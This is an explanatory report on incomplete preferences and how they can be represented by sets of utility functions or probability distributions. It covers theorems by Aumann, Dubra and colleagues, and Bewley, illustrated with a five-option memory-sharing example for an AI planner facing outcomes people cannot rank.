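# Incomplete preferences and sets of utility functions: how to plan when human evaluations are undefined

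## What an incomplete preference is

An AI planner is a program that searches through possible courses of action, predicts the outcome of each, and picks the one with the best outcome. The ratings it needs to compare outcomes usually come from people. Designers write them down, or the program infers them from human judgments. This works while the outcomes resemble ones people have already judged, but a planner that searches widely will eventually consider outcomes that don't. Suppose it proposes a world in which people share memories directly, so that one person can recall another's childhood from the inside. Nobody has lived in such a world, and people who try to compare it with the present one may be unable to call it better, worse, or equally good.

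At that point the human evaluation is undefined, not low or middling. If the planner assigns the new world a low number, it will avoid that world as though people disliked it. If it assigns the same number as for the present, it will treat the two as interchangeable, and the smallest extra benefit on either side will determine its choice. People hold neither view. They have what decision theorists call an incomplete preference, an ordering that ranks many pairs of options and leaves others unranked.

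Planners in use seldom allow for such gaps. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes a self-driving car's planning module that adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy use, then takes the path with the best total. Engineers set the weights through test scenarios, and Wang notes that nobody claims the weights amount to a defensible ethical judgment about risk. The total still ranks every pair of paths. A contributor to the forum LessWrong, in *why universal comparability of utility*, called it "a huge assumption" that an agent could rank every pair of whole states of the world. The contributor gave the example of comparing a world where the only food is peach ice cream with a world where Shakespeare never existed. Having no idea how to compare the two, the contributor added, is very different from being indifferent between them.

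### Preferences, lotteries and utility functions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person or group evaluates one thing relative to another. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices instead, without reference to mental states. His definition makes it hard to say that someone's preferences have a gap, because a person who must take one of two options will take one, and that counts as preferring it. Economists have mostly not gone that far, and this report uses the evaluative sense.

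The theory starts from a single relation between options, "at least as good as", written ≽. A person prefers A to B when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. She is indifferent between them when both hold. If neither holds, A and B are unranked. Completeness is the axiom that no two options are unranked. Transitivity is the axiom that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

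A gap in a preference ordering makes choosing difficult only when it is among the top options. Someone who must pick one of five objects and prefers the first to all the others doesn't need to rank the remaining four.

Most real choices have uncertain results, which the theory represents as lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with probabilities that add up to one, so an outcome that is sure to happen is also a lottery. Two further axioms concern lotteries. Independence requires that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, whatever C is. Continuity requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. This rules out an outcome so good or so bad that no change in its probability could make up for it.

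A utility function assigns a number to every outcome. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' numbers, weighted by their probabilities. In the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity, there is a utility function for which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, as with temperature scales. Her preferences look as if she were maximising expected utility, whether or not she has the numbers in mind.

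The proof uses completeness when it assigns a utility to each outcome. For any outcome B between the best and the worst, the utility of B is the probability p at which she is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. When p is close to one she prefers the lottery, and when p is close to zero she prefers B. Completeness means that at every value in between she either has a preference or is indifferent, so her preference switches at a single point. Without completeness, there may be a range of values, perhaps from 0.3 to 0.7, at which she neither has a preference nor is indifferent, and her preferences don't determine which number in that range is the utility of B.

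Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about the completeness axiom. They conceded that a person may sometimes be unable to say either which of two alternatives she prefers or that they are equally desirable, and that a theory allowing for this might be more realistic. They kept completeness because it made the theory simpler. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a parallel theory without it. He thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. The others are also inaccurate as descriptions of real life, but he found completeness hard to accept even as a standard for rational people. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, later proved that the remaining axioms lead to a set of utility functions instead of a single one.

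### Five options and two utility functions

A set of utility functions can represent a gap in people's preferences. Suppose a planner considers five options, and two utility functions are consistent with every comparison people actually make. Such functions are admissible, and together they form the admissible set. Both depend on health, friendship and privacy, but the first counts shared memory as a closer form of friendship and the second counts it as a loss of privacy.

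| Option | First function (friendship) | Second function (privacy) |
|---|---|---|
| S: things stay as they are | 4 | 4 |
| R: a familiar reform | 5 | 5 |
| P: a limited trial of memory sharing | 6 | 4.2 |
| W: a world where people share memories directly | 10 | 1 |
| W+: the same world with slightly better health | 10.5 | 1.5 |

The two functions might belong to one person who evaluates the options in both ways, or to two groups within a population. In either case, the unanimity rule produces a preference ordering in which one option is preferred to another only if every function in the admissible set gives it the higher number. R is preferred to S, since 5 exceeds 4 in both columns. P is also preferred to S, though only narrowly on the privacy function, and W+ is preferred to W. The other seven of the ten pairs are unranked. For example, W is not ranked against R because it is far ahead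 on friendship and far behind on privacy. R, P and W+ are undominated, meaning that no available option is preferred to any of them, so choosing among them requires a further rule.

The numbers represent how much risk a person with that utility function would accept. On the friendship function, R is exactly as good as a lottery that yields W with probability one sixth and S otherwise, since 10/6 + 4 × 5/6 = 5. If the probability of W is any higher, the lottery is better than R. On the privacy function, R is better than both W and S, so it is better than any lottery between them. The two functions therefore rank both gambles and sure outcomes differently. An even chance of W or S has an expected utility of 7 on the friendship function, which is higher than R's, and 2.5 on the privacy function, which is lower than R's, so it is also unranked against R.

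Each function has its own zero point and unit, so under the theorem only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Multiplying every privacy number by ten would not change any of the ten verdicts. A rule that compares a 5 in one column with a 10 in the other needs the further assumption that the two columns share a scale.

### The small improvement test

The small improvement test shows that people who cannot choose between R and W are not indifferent between them. W+ is slightly better than W, because everyone agrees that better health is an improvement. If people were indifferent between R and W, then by transitivity anything better than W would also be better than R, so W+ would be better than R. But W+ and R are still unranked, because the privacy function gives R 5 and W+ only 1.5.

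The same test works when we make an option slightly worse. S is a slightly worse version of R, so if R and W were equally good, W would be better than S. But W and S are unranked, so R and W are not equally good. Any improvement to one option breaks indifference, whereas a gap can remain after a small improvement.

Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, hinted at this reasoning in 1954. R. Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa, and philosophers later applied it to value as well as preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the best-known case, which comes from Joseph Raz. A person could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, and neither career seems better than the other. If the two were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem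 to be.

The test assumes that indifference is transitive, but sometimes it is not. Suppose there are a thousand cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the rest with one grain more than the cup before. A drinker who dislikes sugar cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, yet she clearly prefers the first cup to the last. A single improvement cannot show whether people's preferences between R and W are incomplete or whether they just fail to notice small differences, but several improvements can. R might lie between W and W+, too close to either for people to feel the difference, while W+ is just noticeably better than W. In that case, two noticeable improvements in a row would make W noticeably better than R. In the example, however, the two remain unranked after seven improvements the size of the step from W to W+, because the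 privacy function still gives R 5 and the improved W only 4.5.

Vagueness is harder to exclude. "Better" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, so "W+ is better than R" may be neither true nor false, but the test needs it to be plainly false. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, therefore objects that the test cannot distinguish a real lack of ranking from vagueness in the word "better". Definite indifference is still ruled out, because if people were definitely indifferent between R and W, W+ would definitely be better than R.

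Wang uses the test to argue that AI agents designed as optimisers cannot recognise a gap. A weighted total always makes one option better or declares a tie. The usual alternative, Pareto optimisation, returns an unranked list of every option that cannot be improved on one objective without a loss on another. This list does not separate cases that people distinguish. Wang's shopper may be indifferent between a bundle of three apples and four oranges and a bundle of one apple and seven oranges, or she may be unable to rank them, but both bundles appear on the list either way. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake would also both appear on it, even though the choice between them is easy.

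The argument is convincing for a planner that stores one number per option or per objective. It is weaker against a planner that stores an admissible set, because each admissible function already weighs all the objectives together. Indifference then appears as a tie on every function, and a gap appears when the functions rank the options differently. Wang allows for something like this and explores an ensemble of evaluators as a remedy. He also accepts that the argument does not apply directly to large language models, which can write that a choice is hard.

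### Sources of a gap, and what a planner can do

A gap may come from ignorance, when people have a preference but have not yet worked it out; from vagueness in what they mean by "better"; or from a real lack of preference, which would remain even with more facts and more precise language. The formal models mostly leave the source unspecified. The two columns in the table could be two guesses at one true utility function, two ways of making a vague word precise, or a complete description of what people want, with nothing left for them to discover.

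For a planner, incomplete preferences differ in whether people can resolve them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes incompleteness that people can resolve in exactly one way (typically by learning or reflecting), in several ways, or not at all. Its examples of the last kind include choosing between the death of two acquaintances and the death of one friend, and between the destruction of the pyramids at Giza and the extinction of the giant panda. If people would all reach the same view of shared memory after a month of thought, the planner can wait a month. If they could settle on either view, the answer may depend on who asks and how.

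A planner that meets a gap has three options. It can defer by stopping, reporting that R and W+ are unranked, and letting people decide, which helps only to the extent that people can decide. It can keep to outcomes that every admissible utility function rates well, which in the example favours R and gives up whatever good there is in shared memory. Or it can build a completion, a complete ordering that keeps every comparison people make and fills in the rest. For example, averaging the two columns puts W+ first, with 6 against 5 for R. The average keeps the three rankings that people hold and adds seven that they do not, including the ranking of W+ above R that decides the choice.

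## Theorems that replace one utility function with a set

The table of five options showed which pairs two utility functions leave unranked. The designers of a planner face the reverse problem. They can ask people to compare options, but for some pairs they will get no answer. They then need to know whether any utility functions reproduce exactly the comparisons people make and leave exactly the same pairs unranked. A representation theorem answers this kind of question. It gives conditions that preferences meet if and only if some function, or set of functions, describes those preferences in a specified way.

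Such a theorem does not prove that anyone's preferences meet the conditions, that people have the functions in mind when they choose, or that violating the conditions is irrational. Experimenters have found many people who violate completeness, transitivity or independence. But no finite number of choices could contradict continuity, which Hara, Ok and Riella (2015) call "empirically untestable" in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*.

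The same behaviour can also fit more than one theorem. Suppose people choose W+ over W but show no preference between R and either of them. They may be unable to rank R against either, or they may be indifferent between R and each of them, with indifference that is not transitive. Hara and colleagues prove a theorem for the second description. If preferences are complete and continuous and satisfy independence, and strict preference is transitive though indifference need not be, there is a set of utility functions for which one lottery is at least as good as another whenever at least one function rates it at least as high. With the friendship and privacy functions, this rule makes R and W equally good, since each has the higher number on one function. It also yields the same three strict preferences as the unanimity rule. Choices alone cannot show which description is right, because that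 depends on whether people who hesitate mean that the options are equally good or that they cannot compare them.

### One function that respects every preference

Aumann dropped completeness but kept transitivity, independence and a weak form of continuity. For lotteries over a finite list of outcomes, he proved that there is still a utility function that gives a preferred lottery a higher expected utility and gives two lotteries equal expected utility if people are indifferent between them. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem the converses also hold, so a higher expected utility always means a preference. Without completeness, the lottery with the higher expected utility may be preferred, or the two lotteries may be incomparable.

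The average of the two columns is a function of this kind. It keeps people's three rankings and adds seven more, so someone who saw only its five numbers (S 4, R 5, P 5.1, W 5.5 and W+ 6) could not tell which of the ten comparisons people had made.

A planner can still use such a function to find an undominated option. The option with the highest number is undominated, because any option people preferred to it would have a higher number. But the theorem guarantees only that some such function exists, and different functions can select different options. For example, an average that puts nine tenths of the weight on privacy also respects every preference. It gives R a score of 5 and W+ a score of 2.4, so it ranks R first.

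Aumann's reasons for rejecting completeness as a norm bear directly on novel outcomes. He argued that some choices are highly hypothetical and a person will never face them, while others are too complex for her to judge. In either case she may feel that she has no honest answer, and he saw nothing rational in forcing her to give one.

Aumann's continuity condition was weaker than the usual one. When p is below one sixth, both functions rate R above the lottery that yields W with probability p and S otherwise. At one sixth, the friendship function rates the two equally and the privacy function still rates R higher. Standard continuity requires R to be at least as good as the lottery at this point too, because it is at least as good at every lower p. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) explain in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* that Aumann thought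 this condition too strong for his purposes. His own requires only that people not prefer the lottery at one sixth, so they may leave the pair unranked.

The two conditions differ at a single probability, yet some theorems hold under one and fail under the other. In 1964 Aumann reported that Theorem B of his paper was false as stated. According to his correction, it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preference ordering, as the two columns do here, or if either of two stronger forms of continuity replaces the weak one. Theorem C needed a corresponding correction. Theorem A, which supplies the single function, needed none, and *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* (Herzberg 2009) still relied on it. A second, one-page correction, *Another corrigendum to utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2019), fixes what the Econometric Society's *Online Comments* describe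 as a minor error.

### A set of functions that reproduces the whole ordering

The theorem that Dubra and colleagues published in final form in 2004 concerns lotteries over a set X of prizes, where X must be a compact metric space. "Metric" means that a distance is defined between any two prizes, and "compact" means that every infinite sequence of prizes has a subsequence that converges to a prize in X. Any finite set of prizes qualifies, and so does the set of all sums of money from zero to a million dollars, but the set of all sums with no upper limit does not.

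Let people's preferences over these lotteries be transitive and satisfy independence, and let every lottery be at least as good as itself. Suppose they also satisfy a strong form of continuity: if one sequence of lotteries approaches p, another approaches q, and each member of the first is at least as good as the matching member of the second, then p is at least as good as q. The theorem is that preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a set U of continuous utility functions on X such that, for all lotteries p and q,

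p ≽ q if and only if E(u, p) ≥ E(u, q) for every u in U,

where E(u, p) is the expected utility of p under the function u. This is the unanimity rule, and it now describes the ordering exactly. If the preferences also happen to be complete, one function is enough and the result is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

According to the formula, people prefer p to q when every function rates p at least as high as q and at least one rates it higher. So R is better than the lottery that yields W with probability one sixth, even though the friendship function rates the two equally. None of the ten pairs in the table involves a tie, so a rule that required every function to rate the better option higher would give the same results for them.

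### The geometry of the proof

The proof represents preferences as a shape. Suppose that moving from one lottery over S, R and W to another changes the probability of R by r and the probability of W by w, with S making up the difference. The move raises the friendship function's expected utility by r + 6w, because R is worth 1 more than S on that function and W is worth 6 more. It raises the privacy function's by r − 3w. People count the move as an improvement when neither r + 6w nor r − 3w is negative.

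If we plot r and w on two axes, with "no change" at the origin, the improvements form a wedge with its tip at the origin. Along one edge, R gains three points of probability for each point W gains, and the privacy function is indifferent. Along the other, R gains six points for each point W loses, and the friendship function is indifferent. A change from R to W has r = −1 and w = 1. Both this change and its reverse lie outside the wedge, so R and W are unranked. A complete ordering has a single utility function, and its wedge widens to half the plane, so every change or its reverse is an improvement.

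The general proof follows the same lines:

1. By independence, whether a change is an improvement does not depend on the lottery it starts from. Nor does it depend on the size of the change, so only its direction matters.
2. By transitivity, two improvements one after the other make an improvement. The directions of improvement therefore form a convex cone, the general version of the wedge.
3. By continuity, the cone includes its own edges, which makes it closed.
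4. For any direction outside a closed convex cone, there is a flat surface through the tip with the whole cone on one side and that direction on the other. This is the separating hyperplane theorem, a standard result in geometry.

Each such surface corresponds to a utility function that is consistent with every comparison people make and inconsistent with one they do not make. Taking one such function for each direction outside the cone gives the set U. The proof is harder with infinitely many prizes, partly because the utility functions must be continuous.

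Two functions were enough for a flat wedge, but the theorem doesn't limit their number. Suppose the outcomes are ways of life, each with a position on a two-dimensional map of customs and a level of welfare. People count a move as an improvement only if it raises welfare by at least the distance it covers on the map. This adapts an example that McCarthy and colleagues use for another purpose. The cone of improvements is now round, with infinitely many flat surfaces touching it, so no finite set of utility functions reproduces the ordering. A planner that stored a finite set would get some comparisons wrong near the cone's edge.

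### How far the set is unique

Many different sets represent the same ordering. Starting from one set, we can add a constant to any function, multiply any function by a positive number, or include sums of functions and limits of sequences of functions without changing any verdict. Dubra and colleagues proved for their setting that two sets represent the same ordering exactly when these steps generate the same collection of functions from both. McCarthy and colleagues proved this uniqueness result for a more general setting.

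In the example, the utility functions that agree with all of people's comparisons are the weighted sums of the two columns, plus any constant. Adding any average of the columns to the admissible set changes no comparison, but removing either column would rank options that people leave unranked. The number of functions on each side of a disagreement is therefore arbitrary. A designer could add a thousand averages that give friendship more weight, and W+ would then beat R on nearly every function in the set, though people's preferences had not changed. A rule that counts functions needs a reason from outside the theorem for its choice of functions.

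Uniqueness also shows that weighted sums can miss an undominated option. P, the limited trial of memory sharing, is undominated among the five options, yet no weighted average of the columns puts it first. To beat R, P needs more than four ninths of the weight on friendship, and at any such weight W+ scores above 5.5, ahead of both. This happens because a lottery between R and W+ beats P on both columns. An 80 per cent chance of R and a 20 per cent chance of W+ has an expected utility of 6.1 on friendship and 4.3 on privacy, while P has 6 and 4.2. If the planner can randomise, people prefer the lottery to P.

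An average that gives positive weight to both columns assigns a higher number to whichever option is strictly preferred, so it is one of the functions in Aumann's theorem. A column by itself is not, since the friendship function gives the same number to R and to the one-sixth lottery, although people prefer R. Dubra and colleagues proved that a function of Aumann's kind always exists in their setting too.

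### Without continuity

When X is finite, the standard continuity condition described above, which concerns only mixtures of a pair of lotteries, is enough to guarantee that a set of utility functions exists. McCarthy and colleagues expected this to hold in general but found that it doesn't. It depends on the dimension of the space of lotteries, meaning the number of independent directions in which a lottery can change. If the dimension is finite or countably infinite (its directions can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), the set exists. If it is uncountable, some ordering satisfies independence and standard continuity, but no set of utility functions represents it. The lotteries over an infinite compact set of prizes have uncountable dimension, so the 2004 theorem could not replace its stronger continuity condition with the standard one.

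This problem does not arise for a planner that can number its outcomes and considers only lotteries that each involve finitely many of them. The dimension is then countable and the set of utility functions exists, even if there are infinitely many outcomes and X is not compact.

Dropping continuity allows outcomes of infinite value. A lottery's utility is then a list of numbers, and people compare the lists lexicographically. The first number decides, and the second matters only if the first numbers tie. Hausner and Wendel worked out this case for complete preferences in 1952, and Herzberg gives a simple construction that also covers incomplete ones. In it, preferences over lotteries between ordinary outcomes satisfy Aumann's conditions, and any chance of a special outcome E, however small, is better than any ordinary lottery, whatever people get if E doesn't happen. He calls E "incommensurably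 preferable", which here means ranked infinitely higher, not unranked. His examples are a war worth nearly any risk to win and Pascal's wager, in which any chance of salvation outweighs every worldly good.

A lottery's first number is then its probability of E, and its second is the ordinary utility of the rest, weighted by the probability of not getting E. If one lottery offers a 0.2 per cent chance of E and otherwise W, and another offers a 0.1 per cent chance of E and otherwise R, people must prefer the first. The gap between R and W matters only if both lotteries give E exactly the same probability. Herzberg allows several levels of infinite value, each of which overrides the levels below. Without completeness, the result holds in only one direction, like Aumann's. A preferred lottery always has the higher row of numbers, but a lottery with a higher row may not be preferred, because there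 may be a gap between the two. With completeness, the rows describe the preferences exactly.

An infinite value therefore settles almost every comparison, so it is a poor model of an outcome that people cannot evaluate. To give E infinite value, people must prefer any chance of E, however small, to every ordinary outcome, which is about the most definite judgment they could make. With the order reversed, the model suits a planner whose users treat some disaster as worse than anything else. But such a planner would spend nearly all its effort on tiny changes in the probability of the disaster, and the disagreement over shared memory would almost never affect its decisions.

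Transitivity is also open to doubt, particularly for the preferences of a population. Hara and colleagues assume only independence, continuity and the trivial condition that every lottery is at least as good as itself. They show that a collection of sets of utility functions can represent such preferences, and they call each set a coalition. One lottery is at least as good as another if every coalition contains at least one function that rates it at least as high. The unanimity rule is the special case in which each coalition has a single member. Majority voting among three people is another, with each pair of people as a coalition. If two voters think p at least as good as q, every pair includes one of them, but if only one voter does, the other two form a coalition without her.

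Majority preferences among three people are complete but can be cyclic, and no unanimity rule can describe cyclic preferences. So a designer who surveys a population and records the majority view on each pair can't assume that an admissible set exists. One does exist if the designer records a preference only where everyone agrees.

### Outcomes nobody has listed

All these theorems take the set of outcomes X as given, and the relation ≽ applies only to lotteries over X. A state that no one has conceived is not in X, so it falls outside the relation rather than being incomparable to other outcomes, and none of the utility functions assigns it a value.

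Preferences that are complete over one set of outcomes can become incomplete when a new outcome is added. Before anyone thought of memory sharing, the list might have contained only S and R. The two columns match on S and R, so they agree on every lottery over them, and a single utility function would have described people's preferences. The second function becomes necessary only when W is added. A planner that finds no gaps in people's judgments of familiar outcomes therefore can't conclude that there are none elsewhere.

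Now add an outcome N that people cannot evaluate at all, so that every number for N is admissible. Suppose the reform R carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of N. Its expected utility on either column becomes 4.995 + 0.001n, where n is the number for N, and it beats S only if n is above −995. Some admissible functions put n lower than that, so R and S become unranked, although everyone prefers R to S when N is not possible. A one-in-a-billion chance of N lowers the threshold, but some functions still put n below it. Nearly every real action slightly changes the chance of something unforeseen, so a planner that took this set literally would find nearly every pair of actions unranked.

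A rough bound on N is enough to prevent this. R remains better than S if people can agree that N is less than 999 times as far below S as R is above it. They might accept that about a strange state that somebody has described to them, even if they could not place it more precisely. Continuity makes the value of N finite in every utility function but sets no limit that holds across the whole set, so it does not supply the bound. For a state that nobody has described, people have no grounds for any particular bound, since it might turn out to be human extinction.

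Independence is easier to defend. Suppose people prefer R to S, and compare a coin toss between R and N with a coin toss between S and N. If the coin comes up N, they get N either way, so only the other side of the coin gives them a reason to choose. This argument works even if we know nothing about N, but it requires the mixture to be a risk rather than a blend of real ingredients. McCarthy and colleagues remark that few people's preferences satisfy independence over proportions of coffee, milk and sugar.

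Independence is weaker as a description of people. In the Allais paradox, a well-known pair of choices, many people value certainty in a way that violates independence. People may value being certain of avoiding the unknown in the same way. Someone might give up a lot to reduce the chance of N from 1 per cent to zero but very little to reduce it from 50 per cent to 49, and no expected utility function or set of them describes these preferences.

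Independence also preserves gaps in the ranking when the stakes shrink. In the form that McCarthy and colleagues use, which follows from the ordinary form together with continuity, mixing two lotteries with the same third outcome in the same proportion doesn't change the relation between them. Since R and W are unranked, a one-in-a-million chance of R, with S otherwise, is unranked against the same chance of W. The two gambles can't be equally good, as some people would call them because the difference hardly matters, since R and W would then be equally good too, and the small improvement test has already ruled that out. So a planner that follows the theorem can be unable to rank two options even when no one would think the difference between them worth asking about.

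## Theorems about uncertain beliefs and the status quo

The theorems so far use lotteries with stated probabilities. People who compare R with a one-sixth chance of W know how likely W is, so any gap comes from how they value the outcomes. Most decisions don't come with stated probabilities. Someone deciding whether to support a trial of memory sharing may know how she would value each possible result but have little idea how likely each one is.

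In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are unknown. Bewley (2002) formalized this distinction in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, first circulated in 1986. He had been trying to explain why wages and long-term contracts are so rigid, and models of risk aversion and private information had not helped him.

### One utility function and many probabilities

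Bewley starts from a finite list of states of the world, exactly one of which is true. An option yields some amount of utility in each state. He keeps transitivity, independence and a continuity condition, and he assumes that more utility in one state with no less in any other is an improvement. He drops completeness. His theorem is that there is then a set Π of probability distributions over the states such that, for all options x and y,

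x ≻ y if and only if E(π, x) > E(π, y) for every π in Π,

where ≻ means "is preferred to" and E(π, x) is the expected utility of x under the distribution π. If the preferences are complete, the set contains a single distribution.

This is the same unanimity rule, with probability distributions in place of utility functions. It uses only one utility function because Bewley assumes that people can rank all outcomes once they know which state is true. Every distribution in the set matches any probabilities people know, so gaps in preferences appear only where an event's probability is unknown.

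A bet pays 10 units of utility if some event happens and loses 6 if it doesn't. A person thinks the event's probability p could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6. The bet's expected value is 10p − 6(1 − p) = 16p − 6, which ranges from −1.2 to 3.6. She doesn't prefer the bet to no bet, because it loses on average when p is below 0.375. The reverse bet loses 10 if the event happens and pays 6 if it doesn't. Its expected value ranges from 1.2 down to −3.6, so she doesn't prefer that to no bet either. A person with a single probability would want one side of the bet or the other, unless her probability was exactly 0.375.

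We can restate this as a gap between buying and selling prices. If a ticket pays 1 when the event happens, she will buy it at any price below 0.3 and sell it at any price above 0.6. Bewley thought this explained why people who disagree so rarely bet with each other. If each person had a single probability, any two who disagreed could find a bet that both wanted. With her range, she will bet only with someone whose whole range lies outside it, say from 0.65 to 0.8. In laboratory experiments reported in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl found choices that fit Bewley's model and contradict models with complete preferences.

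### Inertia

The theorem does not determine whether she takes the bet, because taking it and refusing it are both undominated and so consistent with her preferences. To predict that she refuses, Bewley adds the assumption of inertia, that a person leaves the status quo only for something she prefers to it. If she starts with no bet, she refuses both the bet and its reverse. If she has inherited the bet, she keeps it, because giving it up for nothing amounts to taking the reverse.

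Inertia therefore differs from general caution. Suppose she rated each option by its lowest expected utility, a maximin rule that Gilboa and co-authors later derived by completing Bewley's ordering. She would still refuse both bets, but she would give up the inherited one, because its lowest expected value is −1.2 and having nothing is worth 0. Karni and Vierø's *Comparative Incompleteness* (2022) points out that this rule produces inertia only at positions with the same payoff in every state, whereas Bewley's model produces it everywhere.

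Bewley says that inertia is compatible with rationality but does not follow from it, since it would be equally rational to move to an option that is unranked against the status quo. He defends inertia in this way separately for three situations.

In one case, a person following a plan is surprised by an alternative to which she had given probability zero. She changes plan only if the new plan is better under every distribution. Her assumption that the alternative would not appear was false, but Bewley argues that a false assumption is irrational only if she had good reason to doubt it.

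Inertia is harder to defend when she expects the alternatives, because it can then make her miss a sure gain. Suppose she will be offered the bet that pays 10 if the event happens and loses 6 if it doesn't, and later a bet that loses 8 if the event happens and pays 8 if it doesn't. The second has an expected value between −1.6 and 3.2, so under inertia she refuses each bet on its own. Together they pay 2 whatever happens. Bewley excludes such cases by assuming that new alternatives are independent of each other and of the rest of her life. Under that assumption, he proves that some undominated plan always satisfies inertia.

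People cannot plan for everything. Bewley writes that better computers would not change this, because "the limiting factor is imagination, not computational capacity". A sensible person might keep to her plan unless a change is clearly an improvement, which saves her from constantly revising it. But Bewley also shows that ignoring unlikely alternatives can be a mistake. In his example, a person borrows against a future income of 3 or 5, and thinks the probability of the low income is between one sixth and one third. If she ignores the small chance that someone will offer her insurance, she borrows 2. When the offer comes, she refuses it, because insurance would leave her slightly worse off if the probability were one sixth. She would have done better at every probability in her range, however unlikely the offer, by planning to borrow a little more and to buy some insurance if it became available.

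The argument from surprise applies to the people in the memory-sharing example, who had never thought of W before the planner proposed it, but not to the planner, which was searching for new outcomes and could expect to find some. The argument from limited imagination is the best one for a planner, though it supports inertia only as a sensible habit.

### What counts as the status quo

Inertia requires only a preference ordering, so it also applies when the gaps in that ordering come from values rather than beliefs. In the table of five options, people prefer only R and P to S, so a planner that starts from S may move to either of them but not to W or W+. The permitted moves differ for other starting points, even though the preferences are the same.

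| Status quo | Moves that inertia permits |
|---|---|
| S: things stay as they are | R, P |
| R: a familiar reform | none |
| P: a limited trial of memory sharing | none |
| W: a world where people share memories directly | W+ |
| W+: the same world with slightly better health | none |

The obvious objection is that the outcome depends on historical accident. The planner would keep people sharing memories or not sharing them, whichever they were already doing. Even its choice between R and P is final once made.

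One reply is that the status quo doesn't override people's beliefs, because it decides only between options they leave unranked, where the choice would have to be arbitrary anyway. Inertia also guarantees that a planner starting from S never takes people below 4 on either column, however many moves it makes, because every move must be at least as good on both. This is an advantage if S is tolerable, but a planner starting from W guarantees only 1 on privacy.

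The replies don't specify what the status quo is. For Bewley, refusing a new alternative means carrying on with previous plans. This works for a person who has plans, but a newly switched-on planner has none, and the population it serves may have many that conflict. Suppose that firms will introduce memory sharing within twenty years if the planner does nothing. If the status quo is the present state S, the planner should stop them, because people don't prefer W to S. If the status quo is whatever happens without the planner, it is W, and the planner should leave the firms alone, because people don't prefer S to W either. Neither people's preferences nor Bewley's theorem determines which status quo to use, so the designer has to choose, and the choice can matter as much as the utilities.

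### Beliefs and tastes

*Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) separates indecisiveness in beliefs from indecisiveness in tastes. Bewley's model captures indecisive beliefs with many probability distributions and one utility function. The paper characterises a model of indecisive tastes, with one distribution and many utility functions. It also shows that, given independence and continuity, a partial completeness property characterises the two models jointly. Full completeness would leave people with one distribution and one utility function. Under the partial property, people may be undecided about how likely things are or about how much they value them, but not both.

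The two models differ on which options people can't rank. In Bewley's model, people can rank any two lotteries with stated probabilities. In the model with one distribution, they often can't, but each uncertain option is exactly as good as the lottery obtained by replacing every uncertain event with its probability. A designer could therefore describe each outcome fully, state every probability, and ask people to compare the options again. If they now can, their earlier difficulty came from incomplete beliefs.

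The table of five options can describe either kind of gap. Suppose people share one utility function but don't know what memory sharing would do to them. The options have the utilities in the friendship column if sharing brings people closer, and those in the privacy column if it leaves them exposed. If the probability that sharing brings them closer could be anything from 0.01 to 0.99, Bewley's rule gives the same three preferences and seven gaps as before.

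Evidence affects the two cases differently. Suppose a trial shows that the probability of closeness is between 0.3 and 0.6. The expected utility of W+ now ranges from 4.2 to 6.9, always above S, so people prefer W+ to S and inertia permits the move. W ranges from 3.7 to 6.4 and stays unranked against S. If the columns are two utility functions, the trial changes nothing, since both functions already apply to the same known result. *Optimal Consumption–Investment Problems under Time-Varying Incomplete Preferences* (2023) draws this contrast for investors, whose uncertain beliefs come from not knowing enough about the market and whose imprecise tastes come from their own preferences.

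A novel outcome can involve either kind. Whether shared memory would reduce loneliness or increase blackmail is a question about consequences, and Bewley's model suits it. *Should you go with your best guess?*, a LessWrong post, argues against requiring a precise probability for everything and raises the possibility that people are clueless about how their actions affect long-term welfare. But Bewley's model also requires people to value the result in every state. Someone who has never recalled another person's childhood from the inside may know everything about the effects and still be unable to say what such closeness is worth to her. This is a gap in her tastes, though it looks like ignorance. A trial might close the gap, but possibly by changing what she cares about, and then her answer would not reveal what she had valued before.

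So the planner will often face both kinds at once, which the partial completeness property rules out. *Objective and Subjective Expected Utility with Incomplete Preferences* gives a theorem for the combined case, and Bewley's model and the one-distribution model are special cases of it. In this model, people prefer one option to another when it has the higher expected utility for every pairing of a distribution from one set with a utility function from another. *Expected Utility in Savage's Framework without the Completeness Axiom* (Borie, 2023) proves a similar result in Savage's setting, with fewer restrictions on the outcomes.

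### Measuring how incomplete an ordering is

Karni and Vierø measure a gap by its width. For beliefs, they compare a bet on an event with a lottery that has the same two payoffs and a stated chance of winning. The person in the betting example prefers the bet when the stated chance is below 0.3 and the lottery when it is above 0.6. Between those values she has no ranking, so her beliefs about the event have an incompleteness of 0.3. If her preferences fit the combined model, this number equals the difference between her highest and lowest probabilities for the event, regardless of the payoffs and her utility functions.

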